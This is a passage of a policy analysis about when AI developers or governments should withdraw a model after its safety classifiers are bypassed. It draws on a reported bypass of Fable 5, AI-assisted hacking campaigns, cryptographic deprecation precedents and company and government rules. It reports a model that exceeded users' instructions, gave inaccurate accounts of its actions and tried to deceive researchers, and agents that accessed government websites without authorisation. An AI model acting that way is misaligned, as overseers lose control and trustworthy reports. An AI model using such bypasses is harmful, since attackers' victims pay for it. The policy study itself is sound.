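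Resilient Cyber mainly suggests adding context, such as which systems a bypassed model can reach and what it can do there without supervision. That context is important for a company that gives a model access to its own servers, but less so for a model like Fable 5, which attackers can use from their own accounts. A bigger gap for decisions about withdrawal is that none of the four axes measures whether attackers are using the bypass, although Anthropic's own example of the most severe class includes active use.

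### Scoring Amazon's bypass

The scores below are the author's unofficial estimates, based on the public facts about the bypass that Amazon reported in June.

| Axis | Public facts | Estimate | Missing fact that could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested wrote the same exploit | 0 | How the bypassed model does on problems that weaker models cannot solve |
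| Breadth | Several flaws and one exploit, but no attack on a live system | Low, but above 0 | Whether the technique also unblocks later stages of an attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | The researchers did several steps by hand | Low | How many attempts they needed and how often the technique worked |
| Discoverability | Amazon found it within days of the launch, and up to five other companies may have done so too | Medium to high | Whether the other companies found it independently |

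The zero in the first row puts the bypass at level 0, but that score comes from Anthropic's own comparison on relatively simple tasks. If the technique gave access to the full abilities of Mythos 5, as officials believed, capability gain would score 4, breadth would probably be high too, and the bypass would be near the top of the scale. The public facts fit level 0 better, but they don't rule out the officials' view.

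It also matters whether the weaker models answered without a bypass. R Street Institute wrote that the same technique worked on GPT-5.5. If Anthropic's testers had to bypass the other models too, attackers' alternatives to Fable 5 depended partly on similar gaps in other companies' safeguards, which those companies could close. The Fable 5 bypass would then give attackers more that they couldn't get elsewhere.

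In Anthropic's list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find is low-risk work. This supports the company's claim that Amazon got no further than the safety margin. But developing exploits is in a high-risk category that the classifiers are meant to block. Amazon's researchers obtained one exploit, so the safeguard seems to have failed at something it was designed to do, even if the result gave attackers nothing new.

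### What attackers have gained in practice

Amazon's researchers did not attack anyone. Most of the detailed evidence about criminals and spies who got past Claude's safeguards comes from Anthropic's own investigations. In late 2025 the company disrupted a campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model carried out most of the operation on its own.

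By the following summer such operations were no longer unusual. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026:

- A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malware, and rebuild the malware until they did not. It targeted more than 20 organisations.
- A suspected affiliate of the extortion gang ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took login tokens for more than 40 of its corporate customers in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work.
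- A Chinese-speaking group, at least two of whose members were undergraduates, used Claude to look for unknown flaws in network equipment around the clock, and came up with more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

These attackers gained mainly in speed and scale. Spies and criminals stole credentials and adapted malware long before they had AI, but they needed more skilled people to do it. According to CyberScoop's summary of Anthropic's findings, AI has removed the skill advantage that state hackers once had over lone criminals.

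In another Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase, and they included only accounts whose activity they could describe in detail. The figures are therefore better evidence of how the known attackers changed than of how many attackers there were.

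In the cases from December to August, attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable 5 or the Mythos models. This is encouraging, but the public had access to Fable 5 for only about 65 days of those nine months. Detection is also incomplete, so the published cases are a minimum. Zhang and colleagues had Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after it replied, and since June this has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the most urgent ones.

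On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs developed for security testing that let a model carry out many steps of an attack by itself. The attackers ran them on "cheap, capable open models" or on access bought from illegal resellers.

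Buying access to a model is different from bypassing its refusals. Resellers often supply stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model, and the developer's classifiers still check requests made with a stolen key. But the buyer avoids identity checks, and any suspicious activity appears under the name of the key's real owner. One activist in Anthropic's report ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys.

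The NCSC stressed that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them "no new capability". Attacks still increased, because the tools made them faster, cheaper and more persistent. If the cost of attacking an organisation falls from $500 to $5, a criminal with $10,000 can attack 2,000 organisations instead of 20 without learning to do anything new. An estimate of capability gain that counts only what attackers could not do before would leave this out. Anthropic's draft partly allows for this by scoring help highly if it greatly accelerates experts. It should do the same for help that lets unskilled people attack many more targets, since that is much of what Anthropic's investigators and the NCSC have observed.

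### Whether the alternatives make withdrawal pointless

Anthropic and many of the security professionals who opposed the June order relied on what might be called the baseline argument:

1. Attackers can get the same help from other tools.
2. If the model became unavailable, they would switch to those tools at little cost.
3. Withdrawing the model would therefore prevent little harm.
4. Withdrawal would also take the model away from honest users, including defenders.

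The developer should keep the model in service and patch the bypass unless the harm that withdrawal would prevent outweighs what honest users would lose. If attackers do an amount of harm *H* with the bypassed model and would do *H*₀ with the next best tool, withdrawal prevents only *H* − *H*₀.

The reasoning is valid, so the argument's strength depends on its first two premises. The first is well supported for the tasks in Amazon's report, but nobody has published a test of harder ones. How well it holds also depends on the subject. The argument would not have applied to a bypass of Fable 5's first biology classifier, because Anthropic thought the abilities that classifier restricted were not available elsewhere.

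The second premise is less certain. Some attackers have already switched to open models, as the NCSC's account shows. But there is also a busy trade in stolen access to leading models, which suggests that the free ones are not as good. One Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways of getting into a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Stolen keys also provide free computing and hide the user, so their popularity doesn't prove that the leading models are much better for attacks. The NCSC did not say how many attackers used open models and how many bought access, so it is hard to estimate how many a withdrawal would inconvenience.

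### Each release raises the baseline

One objection is that AI companies create the alternatives they cite. Opus 4.8 was part of the baseline for Fable 5, and Fable 5 will be part of the baseline for later models. If ten successive releases each make attackers 10% more productive than the one before, a company could truthfully describe each gain as minor, but together the releases would make attackers 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6 times as productive.

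AI companies expect the baseline to move. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, acknowledges that today's advanced capabilities may later become commonplace defensive practice. The baseline is moving quickly. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the NCSC announced "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest simulated network that the UK AI Security Institute had built for testing hacking skills.

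A moving baseline is partly justified, because defenders use the same models. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that in early November experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. An ability that was dangerous in January may do less damage in December if defenders have repaired their software in the meantime. But the NCSC's warning, three weeks after the experts' assessment, suggests that many organisations had not kept up.

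The objection is a good reason to worry about the industry as a whole, but a weaker one for withdrawing a particular model, since the older models would still be available. It matters mainly for deciding which alternatives belong in the baseline. A downloaded model belongs there permanently because nobody can recall it, but a rival's online service does not, because its owner can patch it or a government can restrict it. If every company may excuse its own bypass by pointing to gaps in the others' safeguards, none of them ever has to act first. Graders could avoid this by also scoring each bypass against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available a year earlier. The second score would show how much attackers had gained from all the releases since then.

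### Ten easy steps can make a hard attack

Comparing models on single tasks can also hide large differences between them. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and a failure at any of them ends it. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The stronger model looks only slightly better in a test of one step but is more than five times as likely to finish the attack. Real attackers can retry failed steps, which narrows the gap, although each failure raises the chance that someone notices them.

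Guru and colleagues found something similar in their data. The attackers behind the espionage campaign of late 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100, yet they used only 30 attack techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. They stood out because they had built software that let Claude carry out one stage after another by itself. Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques was only weakly correlated with risk (*r* = 0.27). A better sign of risk was whether the attacker used AI to move from one machine to others inside a victim's network. The 54 who did had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall.

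Anthropic designed these risk scores, and they include its judgement of each attacker's intent, so they are not an independent measure of harm. Still, they raise doubts about its severity scale, in which breadth depends on the number of tasks a bypass unblocks. A bypass that unblocks five kinds of preparation may matter less than one that lets a model keep working inside a network. To find out, testers would have to have the bypassed model and weaker rival models attempt a complete attack on a simulated network, and compare how far each one gets.

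The public evidence on Amazon's bypass weakly favours Anthropic here. The researchers did several steps by hand, so they apparently did not get Fable 5 to run an attack from start to finish, though it is unclear whether they tried.

### Developers grade their own bypasses

Anthropic ran the comparison that gave the bypass of its own safeguards a capability gain score of zero, and it chose the other models to test. Its results may well be right, but other people could not repeat the tests without the tasks in Amazon's confidential report. Anthropic also drafted the severity scale with some of its rivals. Those rivals have some reason to challenge a score that is too generous to a competitor, but all these companies sell AI or access to it, so they also share an interest in a scale that rarely leads to withdrawal.

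Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors maintaining their own system for scoring flaws, and would prefer an established industry body to take charge. Its first choice is OWASP, a software security organisation developing AIVSS, a broader scoring system for weaknesses in AI. The article's author and representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are founding members of that project. Moving the scale to OWASP would give outsiders more say over the rules but would not remove the companies' influence.

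Changing who owns the scale would also not settle who does the scoring. Government officials are not necessarily better placed to do it, since they published no test of their own in June. Developers could keep doing much of the scoring, because outsiders can often check whether a technique is public or how many attempts it takes. Capability gain most needs an independent tester, because a score of zero for it overrides everything else.

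## Degrees of withdrawal and what each costs

Graders can score a bypass precisely and still have little use for the result if the only response available is to switch the whole model off. Cryptographers rarely face that choice, because they usually retire algorithms in steps. NIST gives each algorithm and key length a status, which Barker and Roginsky (2019), in *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths*, define for federal agencies:

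- Acceptable means that the algorithm is safe to use, with no currently known security risk.
- Deprecated means that agencies may still protect data with it but must accept some risk.
- Disallowed means that they may no longer protect new data with it.
- Legacy use means that they may use it only on data it already protects, for instance to decrypt an old file or check an old signature.

A status applies to a particular use, so an algorithm can have two statuses at once, as Triple DES now does. The risk of using a deprecated or legacy algorithm grows with time, and an agency that finds the risk too high must stop using the algorithm earlier.

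### Triple DES

Triple DES encrypts only 64 bits at a time, however long its key is. In the chaining method that BEAST attacked, the cipher's input for each block is *P*ᵢ ⊕ *C*ᵢ₋₁. If two encrypted blocks *C*ᵢ and *C*ⱼ happen to be equal, their inputs must have been equal too, and therefore

*P*ᵢ ⊕ *P*ⱼ = *C*ᵢ₋₁ ⊕ *C*ⱼ₋₁.

An eavesdropper can see both blocks on the right, so one who knows either piece of text can compute the other. A match becomes likely after about 2³² blocks, or 34 GB, by the same birthday arithmetic that applies to hash functions.

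Cryptographers had long known that ciphers with 64-bit blocks, such as Triple DES, become insecure when one key encrypts too much data, which is why NIST required 128-bit blocks for AES. In 2016 Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent showed in *Sweet32* that attackers could exploit this weakness in practice. They could recover a login cookie by capturing about 785 GB of traffic on one long-lived connection, which takes roughly 17 hours at 100 megabits per second. Nearly all secure web servers still supported Triple DES, although only 1–2% of connections used it.

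NIST responded with a patch and a gradual withdrawal. NIST's *Update to Current Use and Deprecation of TDEA* (2017) announced plans to cut the data that agencies could encrypt under one set of keys from 2³² blocks to 2²⁰, about 8 MB. That lowers the chance of a match from about 39% to one in 33 million. NIST also planned to disallow the cipher in TLS and in IPsec, which protects traffic between networks, and urged everyone to move to AES.

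In 2019, Barker and Roginsky deprecated encryption with Triple DES, allowing it only in existing applications and disallowing it after 31 December 2023. NIST (2023) then confirmed that it would withdraw the cipher's specification on 1 January 2024. Decryption remains allowed as legacy use.

The ban came more than seven years after the attack. That delay was tolerable because the data limit protected anyone who followed it, and few connections used the cipher. But NIST's rules bind only federal agencies, so a private company could keep encrypting hundreds of gigabytes under one key.

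Barker and Roginsky set the same deadline, 25 years after Bleichenbacher's attack, for exchanging keys with RSA and the old PKCS#1 v1.5 padding. In that case they ruled out decryption as well as encryption. An exception for decryption would have defeated the purpose, since the attack works by getting a server to decrypt ciphertexts.

NIST has proposed similar steps for the algorithms that quantum computers threaten. The draft *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) would deprecate public-key algorithms of 112-bit strength, such as 2048-bit RSA, after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. It would disallow those of at least 128 bits, including the P-256 curve, after 2035 without deprecating them first, according to the timetable as copied in PQC Countdown's *NIST's Roadmap*. A large quantum computer would threaten both groups, but the earlier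 date for the weaker one matches NIST's older plan to move to 128-bit strength in 2030.

Regenscheid (2026) presented the same dates for NIST in March. In August, NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still listed the document as a draft. Encryption Consulting reports that the White House budget office has nevertheless told agencies to base their plans on it.

### What it cost to end SHA-1 certificates

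Certification authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates for websites at the end of 2015. Most people noticed nothing, because their browsers already supported SHA-2. Android phones running versions older than 2.3 and Windows XP computers without the last service pack didn't support it, so their users would lose secure access to websites as the old certificates expired. Cloudflare estimated that these users made up 1.7% of browser users, or more than 37 million people, many of them in poor or war-torn countries. Facebook put the share at 3% to 7%.

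In December 2015 Alex Stamos, then Facebook's security chief and later the organiser of the open letter about Fable 5, proposed a new type of certificate for old devices, and Cloudflare backed the idea. Certificate authorities could keep issuing SHA-1 certificates to websites that also had a SHA-2 certificate, and those websites would show the SHA-1 certificate only to browsers that didn't support SHA-2.

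An attacker would not follow this rule. Someone who tricked an authority into signing one half of a colliding pair could present the forged half to any browser that still accepted SHA-1, which in 2016 included most modern browsers. Serving old phones would therefore have prolonged the risk for everyone else. The industry did not adopt the proposal. Nobody is known to have forged a SHA-1 certificate, so the old phones could probably have been supported safely for another year. But nobody could have been sure of that in 2015, when researchers had just found a collision in SHA-1's compression function.

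Card terminals were a harder case because merchants cannot easily update them. In February 2016, two months after the deadline, the payment company Worldpay asked for new SHA-1 certificates because about 10,000 of its terminals could not use anything else. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, agreed to a handful of short-lived ones. The terminals did not need certificates that browsers trust, but Worldpay had used the public system for them and so had to follow its timetable.

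Worldpay had 14 months' notice, which is some evidence against relying on announced dates. Websites responded much better. According to Mozilla, the share of Firefox's secure connections that used SHA-1 certificates fell from 3.5% in May 2016 to 0.8% in October, shortly before browsers began to reject them. The dates probably reduced the total disruption considerably, though nobody can compare it with that of an unannounced ban. They helped people who knew what their equipment contained and could update it, but did little for owners of old phones.

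An announced date is also less effective if people expect it to be delayed. NIST had already postponed the end of SHA-1 signatures from 2010 to 2013. In October 2015, some certification authorities wanted to keep issuing SHA-1 certificates for another year. They dropped the idea only after researchers published the compression-function result.

### Steps short of switching a model off

AI companies also give notice when they retire a model for commercial reasons. In 2025 Anthropic's documentation said developers would get at least 60 days' notice, and it defined a "deprecated" model as one that existing customers could keep using but new customers could not start using. That definition is close to NIST's rule for Triple DES after 2019. A company may not be able to wait 60 days after a serious bypass, but it still has several options.

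| Step | Example | What users lose | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send flagged requests to a weaker model | Fable 5 passes them to Opus 4.8 | Better answers on some subjects | Harmful requests that the classifier misses |
| Disable a capability | Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people in February 2024 | One function | Every other function |
| Limit access to vetted users | Mythos 5 returned to selected US organisations on 26 June 2026 | Everything, for anyone not on the list | Misuse by insiders or through stolen accounts |
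| Suspend the model | Fable 5 in June 2026 | Everything, for a time | Answers that attackers have already saved |
| Retire it permanently | Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016 | Everything | Answers that attackers have already saved |

Not all of these examples involved a bypass. Google acted because Gemini had produced historically inaccurate pictures, and it began restoring the function six months later. Tay is closer to a bypass, since Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by users who got the chatbot to post racist messages within a day of its launch, but Tay was an experiment that few people depended on. There is no well-known case of a developer permanently retiring a leading model because of a bypass.

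Sending requests to a weaker model is the mildest step. It affected few of Fable 5's sessions at launch, and Anthropic says it notifies users when it diverts a request. But after Fable 5 returned with its new classifier, users complained of weaker performance and more blocked requests in biology and coding, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A broader classifier alone could explain these complaints, so they don't establish that the model itself had changed.

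Disabling a capability works best when the capability is separate from the rest of the system, as image generation is. Anthropic came close to disabling biology capabilities when it launched Fable 5. Cybersecurity is harder to separate, because a model has to find what is wrong with code in order to repair it.

Even so, a broad temporary block on cybersecurity requests might have been a workable alternative in June. Suppose diverting every request that even slightly resembled security work had affected 20% of sessions, four times the share at launch. The other 80% would have continued as before, and diverted users would still have had Opus 4.8 while Anthropic trained a more precise classifier. The company would have had to check that the broader block stopped Amazon's technique, which had already got past one classifier. The block would not have satisfied officials who wanted the model offline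 until they had strengthened the government's own systems.

Restricting a model to vetted users takes preparation. Anthropic already had its list of partners for Mythos 5, but a company that has never checked who its customers are would need time to build one. A bill before the US Congress would require some preparation by making AI companies maintain the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, who supports the bill. Throttling, which limits how much anyone can use a model, would do little to stop a person who needs one dangerous answer, but it would hinder an attacker who runs thousands of AI agents.

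### What the sudden suspension cost

Anthropic's customers had no warning of the suspension. Noqta (2026) reported that open sessions ended with errors, while new ones switched to Opus 4.8 or another available model. Programs that called Fable 5 directly got only errors until someone changed their code.

The programmer Simon Willison recorded his last successful request and the "not found" error that followed it, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*. Vercel, a hosting company that passes its customers' requests to various AI models, told them it did not "know if or when" access would return. That uncertainty added to the harm, because a company that may have lost a model for good has to start rebuilding, while one that expects a 19-day outage can postpone some work.

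Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few businesses can have depended on it yet. The same order six months later would have done far more damage. A developer or government that doubts a model's safeguards therefore has a reason to act early, and it is better still to settle those doubts before launch.

The loss of defensive work is harder to estimate. Marktechpost (2026) noted the day after the order that the order had paused defensive projects built on the models. Vetted defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks even though the bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards. They could still use Opus 4.8 and rival models, so they missed only the flaws that Mythos 5 would have found and those models did not. Neither Anthropic nor its partners have published a count of such flaws. The loss may have been large if Mythos 5 was as far ahead as Anthropic claimed, but if it was "not uniquely good",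 as Stamos argued in his letter, both the loss and the danger from the bypass were smaller.

The damage to trust may last longest. *Fable 5 and the Friday Night Shutdown*, written by someone who had just started using the model, advises companies to build products as if their chosen model could disappear overnight, and to keep several models available, including open-source and local ones. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote that developers and their customers should also consider whether they need controls on users' nationality.

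Keeping a second model ready is sensible for a single company and makes the next suspension less disruptive, but it may also make that suspension less effective. A company that responds to the threat of a shutdown by moving to a model on its own computers will be using one that nobody else can suspend. If many companies do this, governments and developers will lose influence over the systems people use, including the ability to patch them.

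### Hosted models, installed algorithms and open weights

A company that hosts a model can turn it off in an evening because every request goes through its computers. It can also search its records for signs of misuse and turn the model back on if the alarm proves false. NIST can do none of this with a cipher. The algorithm runs in millions of phones, servers and card terminals, and NIST cannot see who is using it or whether anyone is attacking it. NIST has to start withdrawing a cipher early because the process may take a decade.

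A developer with a hosted model can wait longer for evidence than cryptographers can, provided that its monitoring would reveal an attack in progress. This advantage doesn't hold against attackers who need only a few saved answers. Taking a model offline within hours also denies people the time to find replacements that a slow migration would give them.

Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and once they are released, anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model in years to run more safety tests. OECD's *OpenAI Delays Release of Open-Source AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2025) records that the chief executive, Sam Altman, stressed that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. Aidan Clark, the company's head of research, wrote, "This one can't be deprecated,"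 according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI released the model less than a month later.

Withdrawing an open-weight model can fully work only before its release, because nobody can recall the weights afterward. Nobody can recall a weak cryptographic algorithm either, but the people who depend on it can protect themselves by refusing it, and they want to because they are the ones at risk. Once browsers reject SHA-1 certificates, a forged one is useless against their users, even if the forger keeps the software. The victim of a cyberattack has no similar way to refuse the model that the attacker used, and a criminal who has downloaded the model has every reason to keep it.

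### Holding a model back before release

OpenAI has also delayed models that it planned to host itself. In August 2026, it told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. It released GPT-6 Astra the following month.

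OpenAI stopped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. In tests, it could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to give an accurate account of what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

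News outlets disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed the model or cancelled it. Ray (2026) reported simply that the company would not release it, in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Gangwar wrote that the launch had been due in October, and in November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. So users waited a month or two for an improvement they had never had. No customer's software stopped working, and nobody had to find a replacement. OpenAI gave up some revenue and a possible lead over its rivals.

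This case is not a precedent for withdrawing a model over a bypass, because no attacker was involved. GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded the instructions of users who had asked for nothing harmful, so a classifier that blocks dangerous requests would not have fixed the problem. OpenAI needed to change the model's behaviour or add controls on what it could do. Holding the model back also protected only the public. Beaumont reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models a week earlier, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation.

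## Who may order a withdrawal, and on what evidence

OpenAI chose on its own to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, whereas Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because of a government order. In cryptography, several bodies share the decision to withdraw an algorithm, and none of them can stop its use everywhere.

### Who retires an algorithm

NIST decides which cryptographic algorithms US federal agencies may use. Many companies follow its list, often because they sell to the government, but NIST cannot punish a private website that ignores it. The IETF writes the rules for internet protocols but cannot enforce them. Browser makers have the most direct power, because they can force a website to change by having their browsers refuse to connect to it while it still uses a withdrawn algorithm.

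The company that controlled the software often acted first. For example, Google set out to remove SSL 3.0 from Chrome months before the IETF prohibited it.

An AI developer has more control over a model it hosts than Google had over SSL 3.0, but it also has more to lose. Google did not sell SSL 3.0, while a developer that withdraws its best model loses revenue and may lose customers to a rival. The nearest equivalent of a browser maker is a cloud company that resells the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Fable 5, and any of them could stop if it distrusted the safeguards. Customers could still buy access directly from Anthropic, however.

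### What the companies have promised

Anthropic once had a withdrawal rule in section 6.2 of its May 2025 safety policy (version 2.2). The rule covered a model that needed stronger safeguards than the company could provide immediately. Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as blocking some answers or having a weaker model handle a subject. If those were not enough, it would "de-deploy the model" and offer a less capable one until the safeguards met its standard. Anthropic also promised in section 7.1 to rehearse its response to severe bypasses, including emergency limits on access.

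Even that rule would probably not have covered the bypass Amazon reported. Version 2.2 set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research. It had no threshold for cyberattacks, only a commitment to keep assessing what the models could do.

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), in force since 8 July, does not require the company to withdraw a released model when its safeguards fail. The nearest provisions are in Appendix A, where the company promises to delay development and deployment when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when those competitors have strong safety measures that it has not matched. Both promises apply only to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. In other cases, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing". Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit,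 but this is not a commitment that outsiders can hold it to.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the first version of the policy, from 2023, included a commitment to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic changed this commitment, arguing that a developer that paused alone would let the least careful companies set the pace. That is a serious argument against a long pause in development, but a much weaker one against suspending a model for a few days to repair it, since rivals could hardly get far ahead in that time.

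Under section 3.4 of Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision. Anthropic made a similar argument in June, when it pointed out that weaker models could do the same work. But the extra approval applies to risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months, and an urgent decision about a bypass could fall between two reports.

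The policy still has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic covers them in a separate compliance framework for California's AI law, which also describes how the company responds to safety incidents.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) has a clearer rule for release than for withdrawal. Under section 2.5, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds enough protection. These risks include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. OpenAI also records why it considers the risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might fail. Those conditions would be a natural basis for a withdrawal rule, but section 2.5 does not require withdrawal when one of them occurs. In section 2.6, OpenAI promises to investigate incidents and to "mitigate and contain" them, which could include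 a suspension, but it does not specify when a suspension becomes mandatory.

OpenAI also has an older set of rules, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was working on a new version in August, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during a test.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of 12 companies, including version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. That version, from September 2025, provides for a review of a model's safeguards before general release and for updates afterwards. It does not appear to name any failure that would require Google to withdraw a released model.

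The three companies' clearest commitment is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which all of them signed in 2025. Under Measure 4.2 of its safety chapter, a company that finds a model's systemic risks unacceptable must act, including by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model "as necessary". But each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether its model meets them. In June Anthropic considered the bypass minor, so the commitment would not have required it to act.

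### What governments can demand and what they can order

Most public rules for advanced AI models require developers to give governments information. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they deal with severe risks, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*. The state can seek fines for violations, but the law doesn't let it take a model out of service.

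A developer would also probably not have to report a bypass like Amazon's under SB 53. The law's definition of a critical incident covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that injures someone, certain thefts of model weights, and models that deceive their developer. A bypass that researchers find before anybody misuses it fits none of these. California might therefore learn of a dangerous bypass only after an attack.

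The federal government took a voluntary approach in Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. Agencies had until 1 August to design a framework under which developers could involve the government before releasing a model. Trump had rejected a broader draft on 21 May, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, and the final version has a voluntary 30-day review window, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Three agencies, including the NSA, were to use a classified test to set the threshold for the models the order covers, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.

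The order also expressly bars its use to create licensing or permit requirements for AI models, as the law firm Alston & Bird stressed in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Ten days later the Commerce Department required a licence for Fable 5 under a different authority, export control. Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls to regulate a specific frontier model on national security grounds.

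Export control is a poor substitute for the power to order a withdrawal, because it regulates who receives a technology, not whether its safeguards work. If developers now build the nationality checks that Anthropic lacked, a similar order would cut off a French hospital's security team but leave an American criminal with full access. The government could then no longer use export control to force a withdrawal, as it did in June.

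Article 93 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a power better suited to the problem. The Commission can request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. Articles 91 and 92 let it demand documents and evaluate the model first, with outside experts if necessary. It can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, so the Commission could not use them when Anthropic suspended Fable 5.

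| Legal basis | Information the authority can get | What it can do about a released model |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Seek fines, but not withdrawal |
| Executive Order 14409 | What developers volunteer | Nothing |
| US export controls | What it requires from licence applicants | Cut off foreign users, and in practice everyone if the developer cannot tell them apart |
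| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | Documents, and access to the model for evaluation | Request restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fine a provider that refuses |

The Commission can require withdrawal only from the EU market. A provider can usually tell which country its traffic comes from, so it could comply by blocking the EU while still serving everyone else, including attackers who target European companies. The Act also allows the Commission to hold a structured dialogue with the provider before requesting a withdrawal. This lets the provider respond to the evidence, but it would delay action against a bypass that attackers were already using.

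US law may change. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models, and in June a bipartisan group in Congress circulated a draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Anthropic opposes overriding state laws unless Congress adopts rules at least as strong as those the company has proposed.

### A quick order or a statutory process

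The best argument for executive action is speed. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic one day after Amazon warned the government. If the bypass had exposed the full abilities of Mythos 5, as officials believed, a process lasting months would have given attackers time to use them. Officials may also have classified evidence that they cannot present at a public hearing. Somebody other than the developer needs to be able to act, because the developer loses money by withdrawing its model.

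Ordering a withdrawal quickly has drawbacks when nobody has published the criteria beforehand. An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, although Trump had just signed an order based on voluntary cooperation. A person familiar with the matter called the result a "de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would not dare to cross the White House. That fear can make a developer take a real danger seriously, but it is just as effective when officials are mistaken or have a grudge. Anthropic was already in conflict with the Pentagon, so some people were bound to see even a justified order as retaliation.

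Anthropic does not dispute that governments need a power of this kind. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The same month Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals that includes options for such a process. A government agency could act in four situations:

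1. The developer has not completed or published the required risk reports and evaluations.
2. The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
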